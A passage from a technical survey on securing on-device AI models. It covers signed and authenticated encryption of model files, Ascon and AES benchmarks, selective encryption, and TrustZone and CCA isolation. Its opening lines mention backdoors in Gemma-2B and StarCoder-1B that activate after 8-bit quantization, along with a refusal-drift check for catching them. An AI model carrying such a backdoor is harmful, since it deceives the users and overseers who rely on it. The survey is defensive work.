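Kadadekar offers a less demanding first check, which measures how much the wording and length of a model's refusals have changed. It flagged all ten dangerous builds and cleared 23 of the 45. However, Kadadekar tuned it on those same builds, and a developer would have to recalibrate it for other models.

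Shipping fewer versions saves more work. A model with 3 billion parameters takes about 3.2 GB as an 8-bit file and about 1.7 GB as a 4-bit file. On a board with 8 GB of memory, using the extra 1.5 GB may be less of a burden than testing and maintaining a separate 4-bit version. The 8-bit file still needs testing, because the backdoors in Gemma-2B and StarCoder-1B became active at 8 bits.

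## Encrypting and authenticating the stored model

After testing a compressed model, a developer must get that exact file onto the device and prevent others from copying or changing it. The file passes through a server, a network, a flash chip and the processor's memory before the multiply units use it. Encryption can hide the weights along most of this route, but the multiply units operate on unencrypted numbers, so the weights are always exposed somewhere on the device.

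### Signing and encrypting an update

The developer's server computes a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Before installing the file, the device computes the hash itself and checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who controls the network can't substitute another model without the private key. The public key isn't secret, but the device has to keep it in memory that an attacker can't overwrite.

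A signature doesn't hide the weights from someone who intercepts the update. It also stays valid indefinitely, so an attacker could reinstall an old model with a known weakness. Developers prevent this by signing a version number along with the model. The device then rejects any model with a lower version number than the last one it accepted.

A TLS connection hides the weights only between the server and the device's network software, which then writes a plain file to flash unless the developer has also encrypted the file itself. The usual method for the file is authenticated encryption with associated data (AEAD), which hides data and detects changes in one operation:

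(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

P is the plain model, C the encrypted model and K the secret key. N is the nonce, a number that the developer must never use twice with the same key. A is the associated data, such as a version number, which stays readable, but the device detects any change to it. T is the tag, typically a 128-bit checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The device recomputes the tag during decryption and rejects the file if the two tags differ.

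Encryption without a tag doesn't prevent tampering. AES in its GCM mode and ChaCha20 both encrypt data by combining each bit with a secret, random-looking bit using exclusive-or (XOR). Flipping a bit of the encrypted file therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted file. An attacker who flips the top bit of an int8 weight turns 5 into −123 without knowing the key. Checking the tag detects this change. *Security and robustness analysis of encrypted communications for local home automation* (2026) describes the same check in ESPHome, a home-automation system that uses ChaCha20 with a tag called Poly1305. An altered message fails verification before the application accepts it.

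Reusing a nonce is a serious mistake. If a developer encrypts two versions of a model with the same key and nonce, the secret bits are the same both times and cancel out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker can then see which weights changed, and anyone who has the plain old version can compute the new one.

The device shouldn't use any decrypted weights until it has checked the tag, and it can check the tag only after processing the whole message. If a microcontroller can't hold the whole model in memory, the developer can divide the file into blocks and give each its own tag. A 211,000-byte model divided into 4,096-byte blocks needs 52 tags, which take up 832 bytes in total. Each block's associated data should include its position, so that an attacker can't swap two blocks undetected.

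The update still needs a signature if all devices share one key, because an attacker who extracts that key from one unit can encrypt a malicious model with a tag that every other unit will accept. Giving each device its own key avoids this. The server can encrypt the model once under a random key, then encrypt that 16-byte key separately for each device. However, an attacker can still steal the model by breaking only one unit.

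An AEAD tag doesn't show whether a message is new, and encryption can't protect a badly stored key. *A Reproducible Security–Performance Benchmark Protocol for Lightweight AEAD on Resource-Constrained IoT Nodes* (Atul, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves replay prevention and key handling to the application.

### Start-up and storage

Secure boot checks signatures every time the device starts. Code in read-only memory checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it. These checks also cover a model compiled into the firmware image. If the model has its own area of flash so that the developer can update it separately, the firmware has to check it. Secure boot prevents a device from starting with modified firmware, but it doesn't hide the weights or detect changes made after start-up.

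Readout protection is a setting that prevents the chip's internal flash from being read through the debug port. It blocks simple memory dumps, such as those that Vasile and colleagues took from commercial products, and uses no time or energy during inference. But it doesn't protect a separate flash chip, which an attacker can remove from the board and read. It also can't stop a firmware bug from leaking memory, and an attacker may be able to keep the port open by disturbing the supply voltage just as the chip reads the setting.

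The simplest arrangement on a microcontroller is to decrypt each update once, when it arrives, and store the unencrypted weights in internal flash behind readout protection. The processor can then read the weights directly from flash during inference, which saves SRAM, but an attacker gets the model if the protection fails.

Encrypting the model file in internal flash helps little if the key is stored there too, because an attacker who can read one can read the other. The key should be somewhere that software can't read, such as one-time fuses connected only to a hardware cipher unit. Encryption is more useful when the model is in external flash or DRAM and the key never leaves the processor chip.

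Once the device decrypts the weights, they are held as plaintext in SRAM, or in DRAM if the chip's own memory is too small. Other software may be able to read them unless a trusted execution environment isolates them, and the chip's power use during decryption can leak the key. An attacker can still copy the model's behaviour through queries, as Huckelberry and colleagues did.

### The Ascon standard

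The US standards institute, NIST, began studying ciphers for small devices in 2013, received 57 proposals in 2019 and chose the Ascon family in February 2023 (NIST, *Lightweight Cryptography*). It published the standard, SP 800-232, on 13 August 2025 (NIST, 2025). The standard contains a function for authenticated encryption with associated data (Ascon-AEAD128), a hash function (Ascon-Hash256) and two functions that produce hashes of any length.

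Ascon-AEAD128 works on a 320-bit state, which it scrambles with a permutation, a reversible mixing function built from XOR, AND and bit rotations. Ascon's website divides encryption into four phases:

- Initialisation fills the state with the 128-bit key, the 128-bit nonce and a constant, then runs 12 rounds of the permutation.
- Associated data enters the state in 128-bit blocks, with 8 rounds after each.
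- The plain data follows in blocks of the same size, and each produces a block of encrypted data.
- Finalisation adds the key again, runs 12 more rounds and outputs the tag.

If S is the first 128 bits of the state, encryption and decryption of block i are

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ S and Pᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ S

In both cases, Cᵢ then replaces S, and the permutation prepares the state for the next block. The device runs the permutation in the same direction to encrypt and decrypt, which keeps the code small. A 211,000-byte model has 13,188 blocks and needs about 105,500 rounds. The 24 rounds at the start and end add little to that total, but they account for nearly all the work for a sensor message of a few bytes.

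### Ascon, AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305

*Status Report on the Final Round of the NIST Lightweight Cryptography Standardization* (Sönmez Turan, McKay and colleagues, 2023) describes software tests on eight microcontroller boards. The chips included the 8-bit ATmega328P, the SAMD21G18A (Cortex-M0+), the AT91SAM3X8E (Cortex-M3), the nRF52840 (Cortex-M4) and the ESP8266. Ascon took less flash than AES-GCM and was faster on all eight boards, for both encryption and decryption. Most messages were 128 bytes or shorter, though a few tests on some boards used messages of up to 2,048 bytes.

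The Ascon team's code collection, *Reference, highly optimized, masked C and ASM implementations of Ascon*, lists code sizes for Ascon-128a, an earlier version with the same 128-bit blocks as the standard. Ascon-128a compiles to 1,136 bytes for the Cortex-M3's instruction set, 1,338 for the Cortex-M0's and 3,572 for 8-bit AVR chips. Adding a hash function brings the Cortex-M3 version to 1,454 bytes.

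Ascon is less attractive for hashing, which the device needs for the signature check. In the eight-board test, it beat SHA-256 on only two boards, and only for some input lengths. On the Cortex-A7, a processor core for edge boards, Ascon-Hash takes 88.8 cycles per byte on long inputs, compared with 37.5 for encryption with Ascon-128a. A device that already has fast SHA-256 code should probably keep it for signatures.

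Whether Ascon is faster than ChaCha20-Poly1305 depends on the chip. In tests by Weatherley, described by Sönmez Turan and colleagues, Ascon was faster on a Cortex-M3 for 16- and 128-byte messages, but not in every test on ESP32. Lightweight Cryptography Primitives' *Performance on 32-bit platforms* explains that the ESP32 has no ordinary instruction for rotating a word, which slows these ciphers. The project's ESP32 code is in C, whereas the Ascon team offers an assembly version that uses the chip's funnel-shift instructions instead.

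Tests on short messages also exaggerate a lightweight cipher's speed advantage on a model file. On the Cortex-M3, one version of SPARKLE, another finalist in NIST's competition, was 3.1 times as fast as ChaCha20-Poly1305 when encrypting 16 bytes, but only 1.7 times as fast when encrypting 128 bytes.

Cycle counts from eBACS, a public benchmarking project, show the same effect for AES-GCM. The table gives cycles per byte for short inputs (64 bytes each of associated data and message) and long inputs (1,536 bytes of each).

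| Cipher | Cortex-A7, short | Cortex-A7, long | Computer with AES instructions, short | Computer with AES instructions, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-GCM | 120.6 | 56.5 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| Ascon-128 | 69.6 | 52.1 | 15.0 | 10.8 |
| Ascon-128a | 55.5 | 38.2 | – | – |

Ascon-128, the main version in the competition, was only 8% faster than AES-GCM on long inputs, while Ascon-128a took about a third fewer cycles. Better AES-GCM code could narrow or remove that gap, and Sönmez Turan and colleagues warn against treating the benchmarks as a strict ranking.

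Hardware support reverses the speed ranking. With AES instructions, AES-GCM was almost nine times as fast as Ascon-128 on long inputs. That result comes from a larger computer, but many microcontrollers, such as the nRF52840, also have an AES unit, and a test of software implementations doesn't measure that unit's speed.

A hardware unit also saves energy. *CryptoSRAM* (2025) compares AES-128 in software and hardware on a microcontroller running at 110 MHz. Software used 13.9 nanojoules per byte, while the AES unit used 1.15, about a twelfth as much. Nothing in the software benchmarks suggests that Ascon could make up a difference that large. The test used CBC mode, which produces no authentication tag, so authenticated encryption would need somewhat more energy.

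Chip designers can also build Ascon into hardware. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026) describes an engine for a 100 MHz RISC-V processor. The engine encrypts and authenticates four bytes in 15 cycles and uses 1,677 lookup tables (LUTs), the basic logic blocks of a reconfigurable chip (FPGA). A smaller version needed 1,061 LUTs but took 27 cycles. A version that performed all rounds at once needed 15,603 LUTs and took 90 nanoseconds, nine times the processor's clock period.

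Ascon also has an advantage when the cipher runs inside the memory. *YAVIN* (2026) ran both ciphers in DRAM and found that Ascon-128 was 8 to 20 times faster than AES. This result does not show how Ascon compares with a dedicated AES unit, and even Ascon took 2.9 milliseconds to process a single 64-bit block.

### Decryption time for a person detector

Decryption time is the number of bytes times the cycles per byte, divided by the clock frequency:

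t = B × c / f

MLPerf Tiny's person detector has about 211,000 int8 weights, so B is 211,000. The Ascon team publishes no timings for Cortex-M chips, but Ascon-128a takes 42.9 cycles per byte on the ARM1176, an older 32-bit core. At that rate, decrypting the weights would take about 9.05 million cycles, or 141 milliseconds at the nRF52840's 64 MHz. Encrypting the whole 325 KB file would raise the decryption time to about 223 milliseconds.

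The same estimate can be made for the three boards in *Breaking TinyML* and compared with inference. Each query time below is the published time for 50,000 queries divided by 50,000, and includes feeding in the image.

| Board | Clock | SRAM | One query | Decrypting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 84 MHz | 96 KB | 158 ms | 108 ms |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 170 MHz | 128 KB | 86 ms | 53 ms |
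| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 480 MHz | 1 MB | 36 ms | 19 ms |

Decrypting the model once at boot would add a barely noticeable delay, whereas decrypting it from external memory at every inference would make each one take roughly 50–70% longer. But boot-time decryption needs enough SRAM for all 211 KB of weights, plus about 55 KB more for the working values of the largest pair of neighbouring layers, and only the H743ZI2 has that much.

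The other two boards would have to decrypt one layer at a time during each inference. The largest layer has 65,536 weights, which should fit even on the F401RE, because the working values are small by that point in the network. The boards could instead store unencrypted weights in internal flash, which is faster but relies entirely on readout protection for security.

Repeated decryption matters more for a battery. At *CryptoSRAM*'s rate for software AES, decrypting 211,000 bytes takes about 2.9 millijoules. A camera that checks for people every second, decrypting the weights each time, would use 254 joules a day on decryption. That alone would drain an AA battery of about 10,000 joules in six weeks. A hardware AES unit would use 21 joules a day. Decrypting only at boot avoids nearly all of this energy use if the SRAM stays powered, but a sensor that switches off its SRAM between pictures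 has to decrypt the weights every time it wakes.

### Encrypting only part of a model

An edge board that keeps encrypted weights in DRAM has to decrypt them at every inference. Selective encryption reduces this work by encrypting only some of the weights, in the hope that the readable ones are of little use to an attacker.

In *TT-SEAL*, Min, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measure how useful the unencrypted weights are to an attacker who uses them to train a surrogate model. They first tried an earlier method by Zuo and colleagues, which selects parts of each convolution filter by the total size of their weights. When about half of an ordinary, dense ResNet-18 was encrypted, the surrogate was no more accurate than one trained with every weight hidden. When they compressed the network by tensor-train factorisation, encrypting more than 90% was not enough to achieve the same protection. Min and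 colleagues attribute the difference to compression removing repeated information, so that each remaining weight reveals more.

The tensor-train model still takes less work to protect. An ordinary ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, so encrypting half of them covers 5.6 million, while the compressed version has 1.83 million in total.

TT-SEAL decides separately whether to encrypt each core, one of the small arrays G that make up a tensor-train layer. It gives every core an importance score:

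I(G) = (1/μ) · √( E[ ‖∂L/∂G‖² + ‖∂y/∂G‖² ] )

The two terms inside the brackets measure how strongly a small change in the core affects the loss L and the output probabilities y. E averages over a set of test images, and μ, the average size of the cores in that layer, makes scores from different layers comparable. Computing ∂y/∂G for every class would be slow, so the software uses one to four random combinations of the outputs and averages the results.

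TT-SEAL sets a threshold for how much importance it must hide by encrypting the cores in order, from least to most important. It uses a binary search to find the fewest cores, taken in that order, that bring the surrogate's accuracy to within three points of the fully encrypted case. The threshold is the sum of those cores' importance scores.

The sorted run may include large cores that take a long time to decrypt, so TT-SEAL then looks for the smallest set of cores whose scores reach the threshold. This is a form of the knapsack problem:

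minimise Σ size(G) · x_G, subject to Σ I(G) · x_G ≥ threshold

where x_G is 1 for an encrypted core and 0 for a readable one. Suppose the threshold is 9 and three cores have scores of 5, 6 and 4 and sizes of 100, 900 and 200. Encrypting the 100- and 200-parameter cores reaches 9 with 300 parameters, while any set that includes the largest core needs at least 1,000. For real networks, TT-SEAL rounds the scores to integers and uses dynamic programming. It considers one core at a time and records the smallest total size found for each possible total score.

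### TT-SEAL's saving in time

Min and colleagues tested TT-SEAL on a 100 MHz RISC-V processor built on an FPGA. They report that it cut AES decryption from 58% of ResNet-18's latency to 2.76%, but the two percentages don't seem to measure the same thing. TT-SEAL's decryption took 4.87% as long as decrypting everything, so if full decryption had been 58% of total latency, its share under TT-SEAL would have been 6.3%, not 2.76%.

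All the published timings are consistent with full decryption taking 58% as long as the rest of the inference. The table recalculates the share under full encryption based on that interpretation.

| Model, tensor-train form | Parameters | Encrypted by TT-SEAL | AES share, full encryption (published) | AES share, full encryption (recalculated) | AES share, TT-SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.83 million | 4.89% | 58% | 37% | 2.76% |
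| MobileNetV2 | 447,000 | 15.92% | 41.8% | 29% | 6.15% |
| VGG-16 | 1.51 million | 6.46% | 39% | 28% | 2.42% |

On this reading, TT-SEAL shortens ResNet-18's total latency by about 35% compared with full encryption, which is still a useful saving.

However, the saving probably depends on AES being slow. The published list of the processor's hardware blocks includes no AES unit, so decryption apparently ran in software. A unit ten times as fast would reduce the AES share to about 5.5% with every parameter encrypted. Such a unit could be small. The Ascon engine in *SensorGuard-RV* is about 2% of the size of this processor's matrix multiplier, which uses 84,150 LUTs. The Ascon engine would need changes to process long files, but a chip designer should consider a cipher engine before leaving 95% of a model readable.

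### What TT-SEAL protects against

TT-SEAL's security target is the accuracy of a surrogate model, and the tests used only CIFAR-10. The attacker queried the device for labels on 5,000 images, then created more near the surrogate's decision boundaries until there were 45,000. The surrogate kept the readable weights and began with random values in place of the encrypted ones. Min and colleagues then made adversarial examples on the surrogate and tried them on the original model.

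The table shows how often the original model misclassified these images at ε = 8/255. The first and last layers were encrypted in every case, including the one labelled "readable".

| Model | Unaltered images | Convolution layers readable | TT-SEAL | Everything encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.9% | 89.4% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| VGG-16 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 9.3% | 8.6% |

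TT-SEAL protected ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 as well as full encryption did. The VGG-16 result is weak evidence of this protection, since the attack hardly worked even when the convolution weights were readable.

Min and colleagues repeated the test with seven other ways of making adversarial examples, and TT-SEAL again matched full encryption. But they trained the surrogate in the same way for every attack. They did not test TT-SEAL against an attacker who adapts to it by looking for a better way to recover the missing cores.

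In ResNet-18, such an attacker would need to recover only 89,685 of 1.83 million parameters, plus those in the first and last layers. The attacker could hold the readable cores fixed, train only the missing ones on the device's output scores, and use more images or longer training. This might fail, because the encrypted cores strongly affect the output and many wrong values may produce similar answers. Until this attack is tested, the threshold shows only where one particular training method stopped benefiting from the readable weights.

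As long as the key stays secret and the developer uses the cipher correctly, an attacker can't extract weights from a file fully encrypted with AES, even with better training methods. The attacker can still train a surrogate through queries, but the encrypted file doesn't help. TT-SEAL leaves some cores readable, so a new attack could make the file more useful years after the product has shipped, and the developer can't hide cores that attackers have already copied.

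Selective encryption also leaves the model open to tampering. *TT-SEAL* specifies neither an AES mode nor an authentication tag, and an attacker could still change the unencrypted cores in DRAM. The developer could include those cores as associated data, so that one tag covers the whole model. But Ascon runs the same eight rounds on each block of associated data as on each block it encrypts. Checking the full model at every inference would therefore take about as long as decrypting all of it, so selective encryption would save little time.

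## Running the whole model in a trusted execution environment

Encryption stops protecting a model's weights once the device decrypts them for use. A trusted execution environment can then keep other software from reading them, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Phone makers have long used these environments to protect fingerprints and cryptographic keys, which need very little memory, but a neural network needs megabytes or gigabytes, and often an accelerator.

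### How TrustZone works on phones and edge boards

Arm's TrustZone splits the system into two worlds. The normal world contains Linux or Android and all the apps. The secure world contains a small trusted operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE, and the trusted applications that run on it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, describe the hardware that separates them. A call from the normal world goes like this:

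1. An app puts its input in shared memory, which both worlds can read, and asks the TrustZone driver to call a trusted application.
2. The driver executes a special instruction, the secure monitor call, which passes control to the monitor, the most privileged software on the chip.
3. The monitor switches the processor to its secure state and starts the trusted operating system, which runs the trusted application.
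4. The trusted application leaves its result in shared memory, and another monitor call returns the processor to the normal world.

A memory controller checks every access to DRAM. It can mark up to eight regions as secure, each a single unbroken range of physical addresses. The normal world can't read or write these regions, but the secure world can read everything. The controller also limits which devices can reach secure memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor. A second controller blocks the normal world from accessing the control registers of any device assigned to the secure world.

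### Why neural networks fit badly

Manufacturers usually fix the split between normal and secure memory when the device starts, and they reserve little for the secure world. *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 16 MB of secure memory under OP-TEE on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The three small image networks it tests need between 94 and 145 MB. ResNet-18, the largest, needs 144.5 MB, with 44 MB for the model file and the rest for intermediate results and the trusted operating system. Quantizing its weights from float-32 to int8 would save only about 33 MB.

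Language models are far larger. The weights of an 8-bit Llama 3.1 8B take up 7.5 GB. In *FlexServe*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of protecting them on a board with 16 GB of memory. When the secure world permanently reserved 8 GB, the throughput of a database in the normal world fell from 1,546 transactions per second to 883. Reserving the memory only when a prompt arrived took 6.44 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation, because Linux first had to move other programs' data to clear an unbroken range.

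The secure world usually has no accelerator. The neural processing unit (NPU) belongs to the normal world, where its driver runs and other apps use it. Wu and colleagues found that computation for a 128-token prompt took 30.06 seconds on the secure world's CPU and 1.94 seconds on the normal world's NPU. Giving each world its own full NPU driver is slow and risky. According to Wang and colleagues, switching one common NPU between two drivers takes 32 milliseconds each time, and the second driver would add an estimated 60,000 lines of code to the secure world. A bug in that code could expose the keys stored in the secure world.

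### Sizing secure memory for the model

Xie and colleagues' Smart-Zone gives each model as much secure memory as it needs. The developer adds up the memory required for the weights, the intermediate results and the trusted operating system, then enters the total in OP-TEE's configuration. ResNet-18 takes about a seventh of the Raspberry Pi's 1 GB. Since the size is a configuration setting, the normal world presumably can't use that memory even when the model is idle.

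Enlarging the secure memory region slowed each call because OP-TEE rebuilt its page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, every time. A call took 2 milliseconds with 16 MB of secure memory and 57 milliseconds with 500 MB. Xie and colleagues changed OP-TEE to build the tables once, when an app opens a session, and a call then took 0.14 milliseconds at any size. The rebuilding had prevented deadlocks between competing threads, so the change relies on only one trusted application running at a time.

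The weights also have to pass through shared memory on their way in. For ResNet-18, Xie and colleagues fitted the transfer time y, in seconds, to the number x of 4 KB blocks of shared memory:

y = 179.42 · x^(−0.82)

One block would mean a wait of about three minutes. The chosen 194 blocks (776 KB) cut the wait to 2.4 seconds, and each extra block would save less than a hundredth of a second.

Smart-Zone ran inference 3.13 times as fast as an unoptimised version in the secure world. This speedup came from a compiler setting, which made the code 2.54 times as fast, and a leaner mathematics library, not from the memory changes. Energy use is a better measure of the overhead of isolation. The Darknet Reference network used 11.2 joules per image in the secure world, 7.5% more than in the normal world. ResNet-18 still took 18.7 seconds per image on this board's CPU, which is too slow for most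 cameras.

### Loading the model while it runs

A phone can't set aside 8 GB for a chat model that is idle most of the day, so TZ-LLM allocates secure memory when a prompt arrives and releases it afterwards. In a simple version of this scheme, Llama 3 8B needs 11.6 seconds of preparation. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing contiguous memory takes up to 4.2 seconds, and decryption takes 0.9 seconds. Reading the file from flash takes most of the remaining time.

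TZ-LLM overlaps much of this delay with computation. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the processor can fetch and decrypt later layers while the NPU computes an earlier one. When several tasks are waiting, the processor does computation first, then whatever the earliest unfinished layer needs. After the reply, TZ-LLM releases the last layers first. The remaining layers still form one unbroken block, as TrustZone requires, and the next prompt can start on them immediately. TZ-LLM also saves a snapshot of the initialised software to avoid most of the 2.3-second startup.

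To share the NPU, TZ-LLM leaves the full driver in the normal world and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines to the secure world. The full driver schedules jobs from both worlds, and each secure job appears in its queue as an empty placeholder. When a placeholder's turn comes, the small driver blocks the normal world's access to the NPU, waits for any running job to finish and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. If it opened the memory sooner, a job an attacker had already started could copy out the weights. The small driver also numbers its jobs so that a compromised scheduler can't repeat or reorder them.

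Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, an edge board with 16 GB of memory. Across three benchmarks, TZ-LLM increased the time to first token (the wait before a reply begins) by 5.2–28.3% and slowed the rest of the reply by 1.3–4.9%. With 128-token prompts, the first token took 22.2–55.3% longer, because these prompts need too little computation to hide all the processor's extra work.

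The unprotected model in these comparisons also loaded its weights from flash for every prompt. Compared with a model already in memory, TZ-LLM had an overhead of 8.1–21.2% on two benchmarks and 2.5 to 3.7 times on the third, UltraChat, which has shorter prompts. The highest overhead in any test was 8.5 times. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical to keep the whole model in memory, but a model already in memory is probably the fairer comparison for someone who uses an assistant constantly. Keeping some layers in secure memory between prompts reduces the overhead but leaves less memory for other apps.

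### Protecting scattered pages

Wang and colleagues also considered protecting memory one page at a time but rejected the idea. FlexServe, which comes from the same institute and shares two authors with TZ-LLM, does protect memory page by page.

Arm processors have a second stage of address translation, intended for virtual machines. FlexServe applies it to the normal operating system and adds a small monitor that controls the translation table. When the monitor removes a page from the table, the operating system can no longer access that page. The page can be anywhere in memory, so Linux doesn't have to move other data to make room. The monitor also removes the page from the tables that devices use for DMA. If other programs need memory, the operating system can request pages back, and FlexServe erases them before returning them.

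The monitor protects the NPU in a similar way. During a secure job, it hides the NPU's registers and the ordinary driver's code and data from the normal operating system, then runs that driver in a sandbox. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds.

On a NanoPC-T6 edge board, FlexServe protected 8 GB in 0.57 seconds. The first token arrived on average 10.05 times as fast as with a basic TrustZone design that computes on the CPU, and 2.44 times as fast as with an improved design that uses the NPU and loads layers during computation. After the first token, generation was 3% slower on average than without protection. Other programs kept 97.2% of the performance they had without any language model on the board.

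FlexServe's lead over the improved design comes largely from fast allocation and caching. With caching off and little else in memory, the two took about the same time. Wu and colleagues didn't run TZ-LLM itself, which might have done better than their improved design. In their test, clearing 8 GB took 6.44 seconds, or about 1.2 GB per second, whereas Wang and colleagues reached 3.8 GB per second with four threads on a similar board.

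Wang and colleagues rejected page-by-page protection because the second address translation slows every other program while it is active. They measured an average slowdown of 2.0% and a maximum of 9.8%. Wu and colleagues measured a 2.46% slowdown on a different benchmark, and turn the translation off when no secure request has arrived for a while. The translation table also protects any weights left in memory, so a system has to erase those weights before turning the translation off, as Wang and colleagues point out. FlexServe therefore cannot remove the slowdown while keeping a model ready.

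Decryption also slows inference, because the two compete for the processor and memory. It lengthened the computation for Llama 3.1 8B from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds. Some phones have a cipher engine between flash and memory that would avoid this slowdown, but the test board lacked one.

### Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture

Arm's newer design, the Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), supports page-by-page protection in hardware. It adds a realm world for protected virtual machines, called realms, and a root world for the monitor. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, give the rules that the hardware applies to each memory access:

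| Software in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | yes | no | no | no |
| Secure world | yes | yes | no | no |
| Realm world | yes | no | yes | no |
| Root world | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A model in a realm can't read the phone's fingerprint data, and a bug in the secure world doesn't expose the model. The ordinary hypervisor, which manages virtual machines, assigns memory to a realm but can't read it afterwards.

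CCA also supports attestation, which lets a device prove cryptographically to an outside party which code or model it is running. In the study's design, the phone starts a realm from a public software image that contains no model. The realm then sends the model's owner a signed report on its initial contents and the firmware beneath it. If the report matches the expected software, the owner sends the model over an encrypted connection.

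Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models both in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine. The realm executed 17–22% more instructions in total, because timer interrupts and other events pass through an extra layer of software. They counted instructions on Arm's simulator, since no CCA hardware existed when they wrote. The simulator doesn't model caches or memory timing accurately, so the delay on a real chip could be quite different. The models also ran only on the CPU. Arm plans to let realms use accelerators, without which a language model would remain very slow.

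The same study tested how much a realm hides about the training data by using membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Hiding the weights and returning only labels reduced the attack's success rate by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet-18. In three of the 18 comparisons, the attacker did worse with the weights than without them. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so the attack must have been poorly trained in those cases. With only labels, the attack on ResNet-18 still succeeded 69–86% of the time.

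### TrustZone-M on microcontrollers

Microcontrollers have no virtual memory, so they use a different version of TrustZone, called TrustZone-M. It labels each range of addresses as secure, non-secure or callable, and the label on the memory that holds a piece of code determines whether the code runs in the secure or the normal world. Normal code can enter the secure world only by calling a function at a callable address. Secure code can change some of these labels at runtime.

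Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, used a board with a 110 MHz Cortex-M33, 192 KB of normal RAM and 64 KB of secure RAM. Their ResNet for images takes up 76.4 KB, too much for the secure RAM. Moving the model there would also require 34,865 lines of trusted code, mostly a neural network library. VECODI runs the model in normal memory instead and temporarily locks everyone else out:

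1. Secure code checks a hash of the inference program, marks its memory as secure and decrypts the private weights into a protected part of normal RAM.
2. When a signed request arrives, secure code checks the signature and the number of inferences already used.
3. It turns off interrupts, marks the program and weights as non-secure and starts the program.
4. The program reads the sensor, runs the model and returns control to the secure code.
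5. Secure code erases the working memory, marks the program and weights as secure again and, if requested, signs the result.

The chip has one core, so no other program can run while the weights are readable. This takes only 1,523 lines of code in the secure world, regardless of the model. The inference program has no special access to the secure world, so a bug in that program can leak the model but not the device's keys.

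DMA needs more attention because a device can use it to copy memory even when interrupts are off. Kiri and colleagues assume a controller that can restrict DMA by region, but they explain only how it protects the weights between inferences. Any test of this design should include a DMA transfer that an attacker starts just before an inference.

Inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds, 0.83 more than in the comparison system. Signing the result took another 230 milliseconds. The comparison system also authenticates requests and signs results, so the 0.83 milliseconds covers the overhead of VECODI's isolation but not of those other protections. Authorising a new user, which involves a signature check, took 457 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues suggest replacing signatures with faster shared keys, though anyone able to verify a result could then forge one.

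The test of VECODI kept only the last three layers secret, about half of the model, and left the rest readable in flash. Splitting a model this way has its own weaknesses. Preparing the secret layers took 77 milliseconds, and their decrypted copy took up 38.6 KB of normal RAM. VECODI can also hide the whole model. If preparation time keeps growing at the measured rate, preparation would take about 140 milliseconds per session, and the 76.4 KB of weights would take up about 40% of the normal RAM.

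Interrupts stay off for more than a second, during which the device can't respond to anything else. That might be acceptable for a meter that takes a picture every hour, but not for a motor controller. Kiri and colleagues describe an extension that would allow interrupts but haven't built it.

### What the signed result proves

Ordinary attestation shows which software is installed. VECODI's signature also shows that the software ran. It covers the inference program, the model's identifier, a counter, the settings supplied with the request and the output. An outside verifier can therefore check that a particular device ran this program with this model from start to finish and produced this output. The counter prevents an attacker from passing off an old output as new. The verifier never sees the input image, which matters for a camera in someone's home.

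The program reads the sensor directly, so malware in the normal world can't substitute a stored image. But the signature can't show that the sensor captured a real scene or that the model's answer is correct. A photograph held in front of the lens produces a valid proof, and so do false images fed in through the camera's wiring, as in the extraction attack by Huckelberry and colleagues.

FlexServe signs hashes of the request and response together, so a remote device can check that a reply came from the protected model. A check on the phone itself is less reliable, because an attacker who controls the operating system can alter the app to skip it.

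### Attacks that isolation doesn't stop

An isolated model still answers queries, and an attacker can train a surrogate on the answers. VECODI limits the number of inferences, and Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building a similar limit into the realm's software image. The model's owner could set the limit far below the 50,000 queries that Huckelberry and colleagues used, but a product that classifies images all day would soon reach it in normal use. Isolation also has no effect on adversarial examples, since the protected model computes the same function.

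Isolation often protects the model's owner better than the user. If a chat app runs in the normal world, a compromised operating system can read the prompt before it enters the secure world and the reply after it leaves. FlexServe protects the prompt and the reply only if the app that sends the request also runs in the secure world.

TZ-LLM leaks some information by sharing resources with the normal world. Its memory requests reveal the size of each block of weights, and the normal world can time each NPU job. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may expose the model's structure, though not the values of its weights. Dummy loads and computations could hide the structure, but would take extra time and energy. Power use and electromagnetic emissions can also leak information, and TrustZone does not mask them.

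All five research groups exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat models. On an edge board, an attacker with a probe can still read the decrypted weights from DRAM, because TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory. On microcontrollers, published attacks defeat TrustZone-M's protections with several precisely timed glitches.

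## Splitting a model between protected and unprotected memory

Running a whole network in a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes a lot of secure memory, and on most boards it also prevents the network from using the GPU or NPU. A split model keeps a small secret part in the TEE and runs the rest on the normal world's fast processor, where an attacker who controls the operating system can read it. This protects the model only if the exposed part is of little use to the attacker.

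Developers usually fine-tune a public pretrained network on private data rather than train one from scratch. An attacker can download the same public network, so the developer needs to hide whatever the fine-tuning added.

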